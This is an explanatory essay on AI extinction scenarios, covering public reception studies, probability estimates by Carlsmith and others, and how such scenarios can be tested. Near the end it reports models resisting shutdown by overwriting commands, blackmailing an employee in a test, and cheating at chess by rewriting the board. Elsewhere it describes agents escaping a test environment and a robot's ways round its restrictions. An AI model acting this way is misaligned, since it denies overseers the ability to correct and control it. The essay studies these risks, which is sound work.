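Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times. Each group's headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control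 group read nothing.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. But the headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In May, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In June they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

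This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people forget about bias and job losses, but weaker evidence that such reading makes them expect extinction. The rise on the five-point scale came from a question about how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something, so people could give a higher rating merely because they now accepted that it was possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. A headline also gives readers much less information than a scenario does, and less to imagine.

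According to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigns centred on existential risk have not led to sustained public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the story that relates to their own lives. They argue that public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

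Some readers avoid the subject even when they have good reason to be interested in it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had agreed to advise an institute for AI safety, but for some time he resisted reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he feared acquiring responsibilities he did not want. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without trying to reduce it. When somebody gave him the book, he finished it within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect.

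Gowers had planned to write about Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of omnicide, but ended up writing mostly about the book. This is one reader's experience, and a book has more room to persuade than a short paper. Still, it suggests that persuading people to start may be a large part of the difficulty.

### Vague or specific

The post in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). One explanation Forlini offers is that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, so people had a real example in mind.

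But many readers found the post too vague, and Coxon admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. If an author writes only that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone, sceptics will say that the author can't name one. If the author describes a particular virus released from a particular laboratory, a biologist will explain why that virus wouldn't work, and readers may conclude that there is no danger at all. More detail also makes a story more convincing to some readers but less likely to come true, which is the basis of what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

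*AI 2027* is specific, and was published with research supplements giving its forecasts of computing power and takeoff. This allowed titotal to find the curve that reached infinity whatever the data, and the forecasters replaced their model. If they had written only that progress might be fast, nobody could have found the mistake. Specific claims therefore help an author find out whether a scenario is right, though they are a disadvantage if the author only wants to persuade.

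Kokotajlo makes a similar point about disagreements. He told Sun about an exercise in which participants spent three hours writing scenarios, then taped them to a wall in order from fastest to slowest. Two people who have written dated scenarios can find the year in which their stories diverge, and they know when they will learn who was right.

Critch and Tsimerman reduce the risk in another way, by telling several stories, so that refuting one does not refute the others. They hope that publishing them will increase support for preventive measures. But each story is short and leaves out much of what a sceptic would ask about.

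An author can help readers most by saying which details matter. An engineer, for instance, will object to the hospital deaths in the grid story because hospitals have backup generators. If the author has already said that the story needs only some deaths that the system has a reason to hide, the objection does little to weaken it, because the people who die could instead be patients who depend on breathing machines at home. If the author mentions these patients only after hearing about the generators, readers will suspect that the author would never accept any objection.

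But more detail about extinction wouldn't have satisfied all of Coxon's critics. Forlini wanted to know which projects to shut down, what Anthropic's managers had ignored and which laws to pass. She asked for emails and screenshots, which would be evidence of how companies behave today. No scenario can supply that evidence.

### Who gains from the story

In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of human extinction, and that the public shouldn't debate it on the industry's terms. In his view, technology companies have drawn on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so that the danger of the inventions seems to prove the men's genius. He adds that because the companies also present technical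 progress as inevitable, few people ask whether they should be building these systems at all.

El Louadi adds an economic argument. He calls the extinction thesis an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and says a speculative investment bubble inflates the thesis. He says that as a result, governments focus on rules for machines that don't exist, large companies escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

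The usual reply is that the person giving the warning has no financial stake in it. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that employees must stay for six before they receive any shares, so he had nothing to gain from a rise in the company's value. This answers the charge that he was advertising for Anthropic, but not Ball's view that people in the industry now believe the myth themselves, because a sincere person can still spread an idea that benefits somebody else.

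A similar dispute concerns Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety. His defenders take this as a sign of independence. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* replies that someone who leaves a company over one disagreement probably still shares most of its other assumptions, including its idea of what a safety problem is. This is a fair point and a reason to ask for comments from people who have never worked in the industry.

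Ball's history is less convincing if it means that AI companies invented the story, though they may have made it famous. Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener all wrote about machines taking control or destroying their makers long before any AI companies existed to profit from the idea. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at a university when he described the paperclip machine.

El Louadi's claim about regulation is easier to test, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's reputation for caution didn't protect it when the US government forced it to withdraw two models. But large companies can usually cope with a licensing system more easily than small competitors can, so the established companies could still benefit. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms, although their experiments didn't cover how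 governments spend their time.

A claim can be useful to a company and also true. Tobacco companies would have been glad to hear that smoking was harmless, but that didn't settle whether it was. The industry's interests are a good reason to ask who paid for a scenario and to check it carefully, but the check still has to examine what the scenario claims about the machines.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes a position between the two sides. It compares putting numbers on extinction to the fanciful business plans young founders pitch to Silicon Valley investors, and agrees with Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, that most people predicting doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. But it also warns its mostly left-leaning readers against dismissing the warnings as an attempt to frighten people, because that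 answer suits their existing suspicions too well. An author can act on the remark about expertise, for example by having a virologist check a plot that depends on a pathogen before publishing it.

### Stories that change the future they describe

A scenario can affect the events it describes, and can help bring them about even when its authors hope they won't happen. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors emphatically do not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope that what they depict won't happen. But Kokotajlo told Sun he was seriously worried that AI companies would show the scenario to investors to raise money and go faster. The companies might also cite its account of a race with China as an excuse for cutting corners on safety.

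His defence is that companies would find another excuse if they didn't have this one, and that the benefit of making people think about the danger is much greater. If passengers see that the bus is heading for a cliff, he says, they shouldn't keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate. The two claims are consistent if companies have already decided what they want and most of the public has not, because the scenario could then have little influence on companies and a lot on the public. That condition concerns readers, and improving the scenario can't settle whether it holds.

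Stories may also influence AI models directly, because developers train language models on text that includes stories about AI. Sun asked whether Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its search engine Bing, was strange and sometimes hostile because it had learned from fiction about crazy chatbots. A model trained on *AI 2027* might learn that models are expected to take over.

Kokotajlo thinks the story's presence in training data is the wrong thing to worry about. If a company's AI would take over because of a story it was trained on, he argues, the company doesn't understand what it is building. He compares this to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where the engineers should take them out but the astronauts still shouldn't get on board. He is right that removing the story wouldn't make such a system trustworthy, but the story could still do harm. The example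 of Sydney can't settle whether it does, because a chatbot may behave strangely for many reasons.

A better test is to compare models that differ only in their training data. Tice and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

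The experiment supports the worry in general, but it doesn't show that any single scenario makes a difference, because the researchers added synthetic documents in bulk. It also suggests that developers could address the problem without anyone having to stop writing, by adding examples of AI systems that behave well. The optimists whom Kokotajlo has been asking for scenarios could write some of these. Adding examples would be easier than removing every story about dangerous machines, which would mean removing *Erewhon* and *R.U.R.* along with much of what people have written about preventing a takeover.

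## Putting a probability on the story

People who have read an extinction story usually ask how likely it is. The chance that matters is that of extinction by any path, including the one in the story. Most people who estimate this chance break the question into parts, and the result depends a great deal on how they divide it.

### What each added detail costs

The probability that two events *A* and *B* both happen is

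P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Adding an event to a story multiplies the story's probability by the probability of that event given the rest of the story. That second factor can't be more than 1, so adding an event can lower the story's probability but never raise it. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 35% chance of coming true.

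A step's probability can depend heavily on the steps before it. In the grid story, the ministry closes the school that trains control-room engineers. Suppose the story adds that twenty years later nobody can run the grid by hand. That would be surprising if the school had stayed open, but it is close to certain once the school has closed, so adding it barely lowers the story's probability.

Tversky and Kahneman, who named the conjunction fallacy, found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that even experts rate a detailed event as more likely than a plainer event it includes. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes one of their experiments, with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of the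 same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion, more than three times as high.

In the analysts' defence, each of them saw only one statement, so nobody contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a believable reason for a break in relations that the first group hadn't thought of. Readers can learn of a believable route to an ending from a scenario in the same way. But if the story persuades them that the ending is more likely than they thought, they have to raise their estimate for the ending by *any* route, and that estimate must be at least as high as their estimate for the story.

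Another experiment shows that people weren't just misunderstanding the word "probability". Participants could win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. But the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one wins whenever the longer one does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the lesson to futurists long before he co-wrote the story of Sable. In *Burdensome Details*, he warned that they might spin "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", and that readers might accept many unsupported claims because of a few strong-sounding ones in the middle.

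### Carlsmith's six premises

An author can avoid most of this problem by removing the plot and keeping only the claims on which the ending depends. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument consists of six premises about the years up to 2070, with no named company or machine. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

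| Premise | Probability given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
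| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He thinks the fourth premise could fail because smaller accidents would probably come first and people might respond to them well enough. The fifth is far from certain because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused.

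Carlsmith presented the 5% as a rough estimate. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Readers in late 2026 have better evidence on the first two premises than he had, because companies already compete to build AI agents that make plans and carry them out. Treating both premises as certain and keeping his probabilities for the other four gives 9.9%.

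Carlsmith's original figure of 5% is the chance that humanity permanently loses power, though some people quote it as the chance that everyone dies. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that only about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. If both estimates are right, the chance of extinction is little more than 1%.

Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called that number "much too low". One of his objections is that multiplying the probabilities of the premises makes disaster seem to require a whole series of things to go wrong, when it might happen in many ways. Yudkowsky calls a related error the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to put any step above 90%, so an estimator can lower the result just by adding steps. Five steps at 90% each give a total probability of 59%, even if a more confident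 person would have called all five nearly certain.

Carlsmith lists these biases himself. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six premises, and he points out that a short argument can hide steps it needs. He calls his estimate a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

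Soares is right that 5% isn't a ceiling, but his objection doesn't show how much to add. Working that out requires naming the other routes and estimating their probabilities too.

### When one route is enough

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that every step has to happen. An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several routes leads to it. Suppose there are five independent routes to extinction, each with a 10% chance. The chance of escaping all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of extinction is 41%. Showing that each route is unlikely therefore does not show that extinction is unlikely.

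People who add up routes make the opposite mistake when they assume the routes are independent. Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, for example, all require very capable, widely used AI, so without it none of the five can happen. The table gives each route the same 10% chance but varies how much of that chance depends on a condition all five share.

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each route if the condition holds | Chance of each route overall | Chance of at least one |
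|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the five routes together are no more dangerous than one. An author who says "there are so many ways this could happen" should therefore say what those ways have in common.

Safety engineers keep track of this with a fault tree, which they have long used for nuclear power stations. The accident stands at the top, and the events that could cause it branch out below. If the branches meet at an AND gate, all of them must happen, and if they meet at an OR gate, one is enough. The pathway model by Barrett and Baum is a tree of this kind, with six conditions that must all hold near the top:

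- a self-improving AI can in principle become superintelligent
- somebody builds one
- attempts to contain it fail
- attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from causing harm

The alternatives appear lower in the tree. For instance, several kinds of project could build the first self-improving AI, and any one of them would be enough. But someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance that a self-improving AI can become superintelligent can't give the event at the top of this tree a probability above 30%, however many projects there are.

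Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought the conditions were too uncertain. Their tree also covers only self-improving AI, so the 30% limit wouldn't apply to the slow loss of control that Paul Christiano describes, or to a sect that uses an obedient system to make a pathogen.

### Predicting the ending without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the conjunction rule applies to their own story. In *One Extinction Scenario*, on their website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the story of Sable isn't a prediction, and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. But they add that the outcome can be "more predictable than the pathway", because many paths lead to it.

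Extinction can be likely even if each particular path to it is unlikely. If the future could take any of a thousand equally likely paths and 900 of them ended in extinction, extinction would be 90% likely, though each path had only a 0.1% chance. It is difficult to show that so many of the possible paths end in extinction.

Defenders of the claim often use chess as an example. An ordinary player facing a world champion can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which moves the champion will make. A player who could foresee every move would be about as good as the champion. Under the chess rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99.

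This confidence carries over to AI only if people and the machine have incompatible goals. Chess players do by definition, because one side's win is the other's loss. Outside chess, a machine might achieve nearly all its goals while people lived on, with or without any power. The comparison therefore supports the prediction that we would lose, but not the prediction that we would all die.

Skill also has to decide the result. Chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, and luck plays no part. But a grandmaster who gives away enough pieces will lose to a competent amateur. In a conflict with machines, people would start with nearly all the resources, including the factories, the armies and the power switches. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the popular argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are much more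 intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate.

The game also has to take place. Someone who expects to lose at chess can decline to play, and people can likewise decline to build the machine or switch it off while it is still weak. They may also have some choice about what kind of machine they face. Carlsmith notes that people control much of the process that produces an AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

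Finally, a chess player can be confident in the formula's predictions because players of known strength have met many thousands of times. Nobody has yet competed against a superintelligence, so there is no similar record to support a prediction about the outcome.

The comparison is a good answer to critics who won't believe that a machine could defeat humanity until somebody tells them exactly how, since being unable to name the winning move isn't evidence of safety. But it assumes that the contest has already started, and an estimate made today must also include the chance that it starts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build a misaligned superintelligence and fail to stop it early, a 99% chance that they then lose, and Greenblatt's 25% chance that losing means extinction. The chance of extinction is then about 12%, and raising the 99% to 100% would barely change it.

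One can test whether many paths converge by changing a story at its turning points and seeing how it ends. Critch's three versions of the production web are one such test. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer alternatives at several points in their scenario, and each ends badly, but both writers expected that ending. The test would be harder to pass if someone who expected a different ending wrote the alternatives.

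### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) is about what would have to go right for humanity to survive. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

- *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, and nobody can build such systems.
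- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: the systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

Any one of the four is enough for humanity to survive, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all of them fail. Like Carlsmith's premises, each gets a conditional probability, here assuming that the earlier ones have failed. If each is 50% likely to fail, the risk is 6%. At 90% each, the risk is 66%, and at 10% each, it is one in ten thousand. Someone who trusts mainly in alignment, and gives the four a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of *success*, gets a risk of 22%.

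The most pessimistic of these people thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the most optimistic does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly present this figure as the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and differ by a factor of about three. A writer can make the same disagreement look large or small by choosing which ratio to report.

Their main conclusion is that it takes a lot of confidence to estimate the risk at below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still have to believe that alignment or oversight would save people in at least three-quarters of the remaining cases.

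The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because each of his premises, if false, describes a way for humanity to survive, but the burden of explanation shifts to those who expect survival. In her commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh says that most people assume humanity will carry on and ask what could destroy it, whereas this method assumes destruction and asks what could prevent it. The method helps answer a critic who dismisses extinction stories as speculative, since a worldwide ban that lasts for thousands of years is speculative too, but the critic doesn't have to accept the starting assumption.

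In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc argues that conflict doesn't imply destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but Svarc says this alone isn't a good reason to expect them to wipe out humanity, and asks for a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely to succeed. They add that countries hold back partly because they fear one another, and that a machine vastly more powerful than people would have little to fear. This is a fair answer about a very powerful machine, but it removes only one reason for restraint and doesn't supply the mechanism Svarc asks for.

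Leonard Dung objects that the list is incomplete. For example, many superintelligent systems might exist at once, and those with good goals might hold back the rest. Because people could survive even if all four stories fail, this estimate of the risk is an upper bound. Carlsmith's is a lower bound, since people could be destroyed without all six of his premises being true. Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They think it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list.

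The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people know from experience why guests miss parties. The size of the error also depends on the other numbers. A fifth way to survive with a 50% chance of success would halve the 6% estimate, while one with a 10% chance would lower the 66% estimate only to 59%.

A more serious problem is that the four protections may fail together. A world too divided to agree on a ban is probably also too divided to oversee its machines. Suppose the first protection has a 50% chance of failing, and each failure makes the next more likely, with chances of 70%, 80% and 90%. The risk is then 25%. Someone who considered each protection separately and gave each a 50% chance of failing would get 6%.

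The 66% and Carlsmith's 5% are estimates of different events. Carlsmith's covers the period to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. They also count a drastic fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as destruction. The longer period matters most for oversight. If oversight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing fatally each year, people have a 95% chance of getting through fifty years but only a 5% chance of getting through three thousand.

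### One team to write and another to price

All these methods need someone to supply the numbers, often someone who has thought about extinction for years. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that this probably biases his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, so someone who writes a scenario is badly placed to estimate its probability.

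*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one organisation write detailed accounts of catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisation would then combine the estimates, publish them and write another account.

Their model is the terrorism insurance programme through which the American government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. With this much detail, insurers can work out which buildings and workers would be affected.

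The proposal sorts catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who looks only at the past may mistake the worst event so far for the worst possible one. Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. Writing scenarios moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, so analysts can estimate their probability.

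In a simplified form of the model, the expected yearly loss from a kind of event is *λξ*, where *λ* is the average number of events per year and *ξ* is the average damage per event. An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of $250 million a year. Let *π* be the share of such risks that an analyst would notice without a scenario. The analyst underestimates the loss by (1 − *π*)*λξ*, which is $200 million a year in this example if *π* is 0.2.

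Carpenter and colleagues argue that the separation can also reduce alarm, because underwriters can approach a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of their model, in which the underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. They also consider underwriters as anxious as the writers, in which case the process can itself produce false alarms, especially in the early rounds. Underwriters have to picture the event before they can estimate its frequency, so imagination can affect their judgment too.

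Detail also makes it harder to put a useful probability on a scenario. The street corner and the time of day help insurers estimate the damage, but the chance of a bomb on that exact corner at that exact hour is practically zero. To estimate a useful frequency, they need a broader class of events, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details an estimate needs. The organisation that writes the scenario should mark those details before sending it out.

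They admit that one disaster may trigger another, although their basic model treats disasters as independent. They also note that a misaligned AI might read the published scenarios and choose something that isn't in them, so some scenarios may have to stay secret. And nobody can assign a probability to events that no one has imagined.

Extinction is especially hard for underwriters to assess because they normally learn from past claims, and there are none for human extinction. If they treat it as an infinite loss, any nonzero probability of it outweighs everything else, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against adopting the strictest possible rules because of one horrific imagined outcome. It would be better to ask underwriters only for a probability and debate the value of humanity separately.

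### Pricing the grid story

The grid story ended with a few thousand people living by fishing on remote islands. Suppose the writers now add that the factories keep growing until the sea is too hot for fish, that no machine builds the islanders a shelter, and that the last islander dies. They send the new version to an engineer and an ecologist who had no part in writing it.

The two first remove details from the story that the ending doesn't depend on, such as the ministry, the forty countries and the fish. This leaves three conditions. Each of the two then assigns a probability to every condition, given that the earlier ones hold. The numbers are invented.

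| Condition | Engineer | Ecologist |
|---|---|---|
| Machines run most of the world's economy and nobody can overrule them | 20% | 50% |
| Their industry makes nearly all of the Earth unliveable | 10% | 30% |
| No group of people survives, in a shelter or anywhere else | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 0.2% | 7.5% |

Neither of them has an extreme view on any row, yet the ecologist's total is almost forty times the engineer's. An average of the two would hide this. The table also shows that they disagree most about the survivors. If the engineer adopted the ecologist's estimate for the first condition alone, the engineer's total would rise to 0.5%. Adopting the ecologist's estimate for the last condition instead would raise it to 1%.

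Both of their totals cover only one route to extinction. To include an engineered pathogen, they would have to ask whether it also requires machines that nobody can overrule. If it does, they should count it under the first condition instead of adding it as an independent risk. If they have only an afternoon to argue, they should discuss whether anyone, human or machine, would build a shelter.

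## Checking the story against evidence

When an engineer and an ecologist disagree, they can usually run an experiment, but they can't test the ending of the electricity story that way. The only full test of whether machines would kill everyone is to build the machines and wait. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, extinction cannot be the endpoint of a controlled experiment. Partial tests can be dangerous too. If researchers have to build a very powerful AI to find out whether such an AI is safe, they add to the risk they are trying to measure.

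Researchers might use theory to check the scenario instead, as engineers do when they calculate whether a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a similar calculation for AI would have to include.

### What a model would have to include

Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik and colleagues define an extreme version of it, in which almost any goal will lead to human extinction if a machine pursues it far enough. They don't say whether this is true. The claim concerns only unlimited optimisation, so someone could accept it and still think no real machine will come close to optimising that hard.

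Their argument for the hypothesis has four steps:

1. People can't specify what they value perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A machine with a badly specified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
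4. Restrictions don't stop a sufficiently powerful machine.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade a person to act on its behalf, or build a second robot without those orders. It might damage its own cameras so that it can't see the chalk, or find some trick its makers never thought of.

A mathematical model could help evaluate this argument, but only if it includes the factors the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a rocket. Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that she has pointed it at the Moon's current position, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Alice and Bob may live in a world where nobody has invented calculus. A crude model might still be good enough to settle the matter, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement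 and the length of the journey. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for judging Bob's objection, however accurate it is otherwise. Even a model that includes all three factors can leave out something important, such as the Moon's diameter.

The same reasoning gives five conditions for a model of the extinction argument:

- The things people care about are not basic building blocks of the model. A game in which the machine has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" fails.
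- The machine can alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcome represents human extinction.
- The machine has at least one way round its restrictions. It can work through others who react flexibly, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of the same world, or use something its designer didn't know about.
- Whoever made the model was at least trying to represent reality.

For a rigorous proof, outstanding experts must also be able to work out a near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal. They can do this for some forms of poker, but not for the real world.

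Each of the first four conditions makes a model more complicated and therefore harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction caused by AI may therefore be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real. They haven't proved this. Somebody may yet find a solvable model that meets every condition, and the conditions come from one argument about a single kind of danger, a misaligned machine that acts on its own goals. But they are still useful for judging existing models.

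### A coin game and the electricity story

AI researchers often test ideas in a gridworld, a simple game played on a board of squares. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching a coin and loses 0.1 for every step. The direct route takes four steps but kills a villager, and the route around the villager takes six. The robot scores 0.6 on the direct route and 0.4 on the longer one, so the highest-scoring strategy is to kill the villager.

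| Condition | Coin game | Electricity story |
|---|---|---|
| Human concerns are not building blocks | Fails: "villager alive" is a single value in the program | Passes: a blackout report can differ from the real blackouts |
| The machine can dismantle almost anything | Fails: the board never changes | Passes: factories replace farms |
| Some outcome represents extinction | Passes only if the villager stands for everybody | Passes: the last islander dies |
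| Restrictions have a way round them | Fails | Passes: the systems work through firms and ministries |
| Its maker tried to represent reality | Fails | Doubtful: its author made it up as an illustration |
| Experts can solve it | Passes | Fails |

The result of the coin game is rigorous, but it has almost no bearing on extinction. Its designer can save the villager by deducting 0.3 points for a death, whereas the first step of the extinction argument is that nobody can write such a rule for the real world. The electricity story includes the things in dispute, but nobody can calculate what its systems would do. The author decides what they do, so readers can't treat it as a finding. *AI 2027* does better on accuracy, because its authors spent months trying to get things right, but it does no better on the last row.

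Kovarik and colleagues mention that one way forward is to split the question into smaller ones that simpler models can handle, and experimenters can do the same.

### One premise at a time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for danger in five steps: people specify goals badly, the AI seeks resources and its own survival, it improves itself until it far surpasses people, it resists correction, and people are virtually unable to regain control.

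Swoboda and colleagues say that "existential risk" should mainly mean extinction, but their fifth step ends with loss of control. An extinction story needs a sixth step that leads from loss of control to everyone's death.

Researchers can study some of these steps without reproducing the ending. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover from a disruption. Detection counts as timely only if people can still do something about the problem. The ministry in the electricity story could run 100 drills in which the system hides a power failure. If the inspectors notice 80 of the failures in time and fix 60 of those, they prevent harm in 60% of the drills.

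That 60% would apply only to the present system, the present inspectors and the kinds of failure someone thought to include. A more capable system might hide its failures better, so the ministry would have to repeat the drills after every upgrade.

### What models do in the laboratory

The first of the five steps has the best support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead. Another program seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, but it had learned to recognise which hospital took them. Neither program was dangerous, but both had learned something other than what their makers intended.

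There is less evidence about the second and fourth steps, and people dispute what it means. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of the tests. In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", models played a company's AI assistant. In the best-known case, an employee might block the assistant's objective, and the assistant learned from an email that the employee was having an affair. Models sometimes blackmailed the employee.

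To test whether models would resist being shut down, researchers gave them a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another test, models played chess against a very strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%.

The chess result shows that a model may cheat to win, but not that models gather money or computing power for later use, which matters more to an extinction story. Researchers have better evidence about whether models seek reward.

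Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart by watching them, so the team changed what the models believed.

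Researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader likes one style of programming and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then uses the style it learned the grader likes more than the other copy does, the copies are following the grader.

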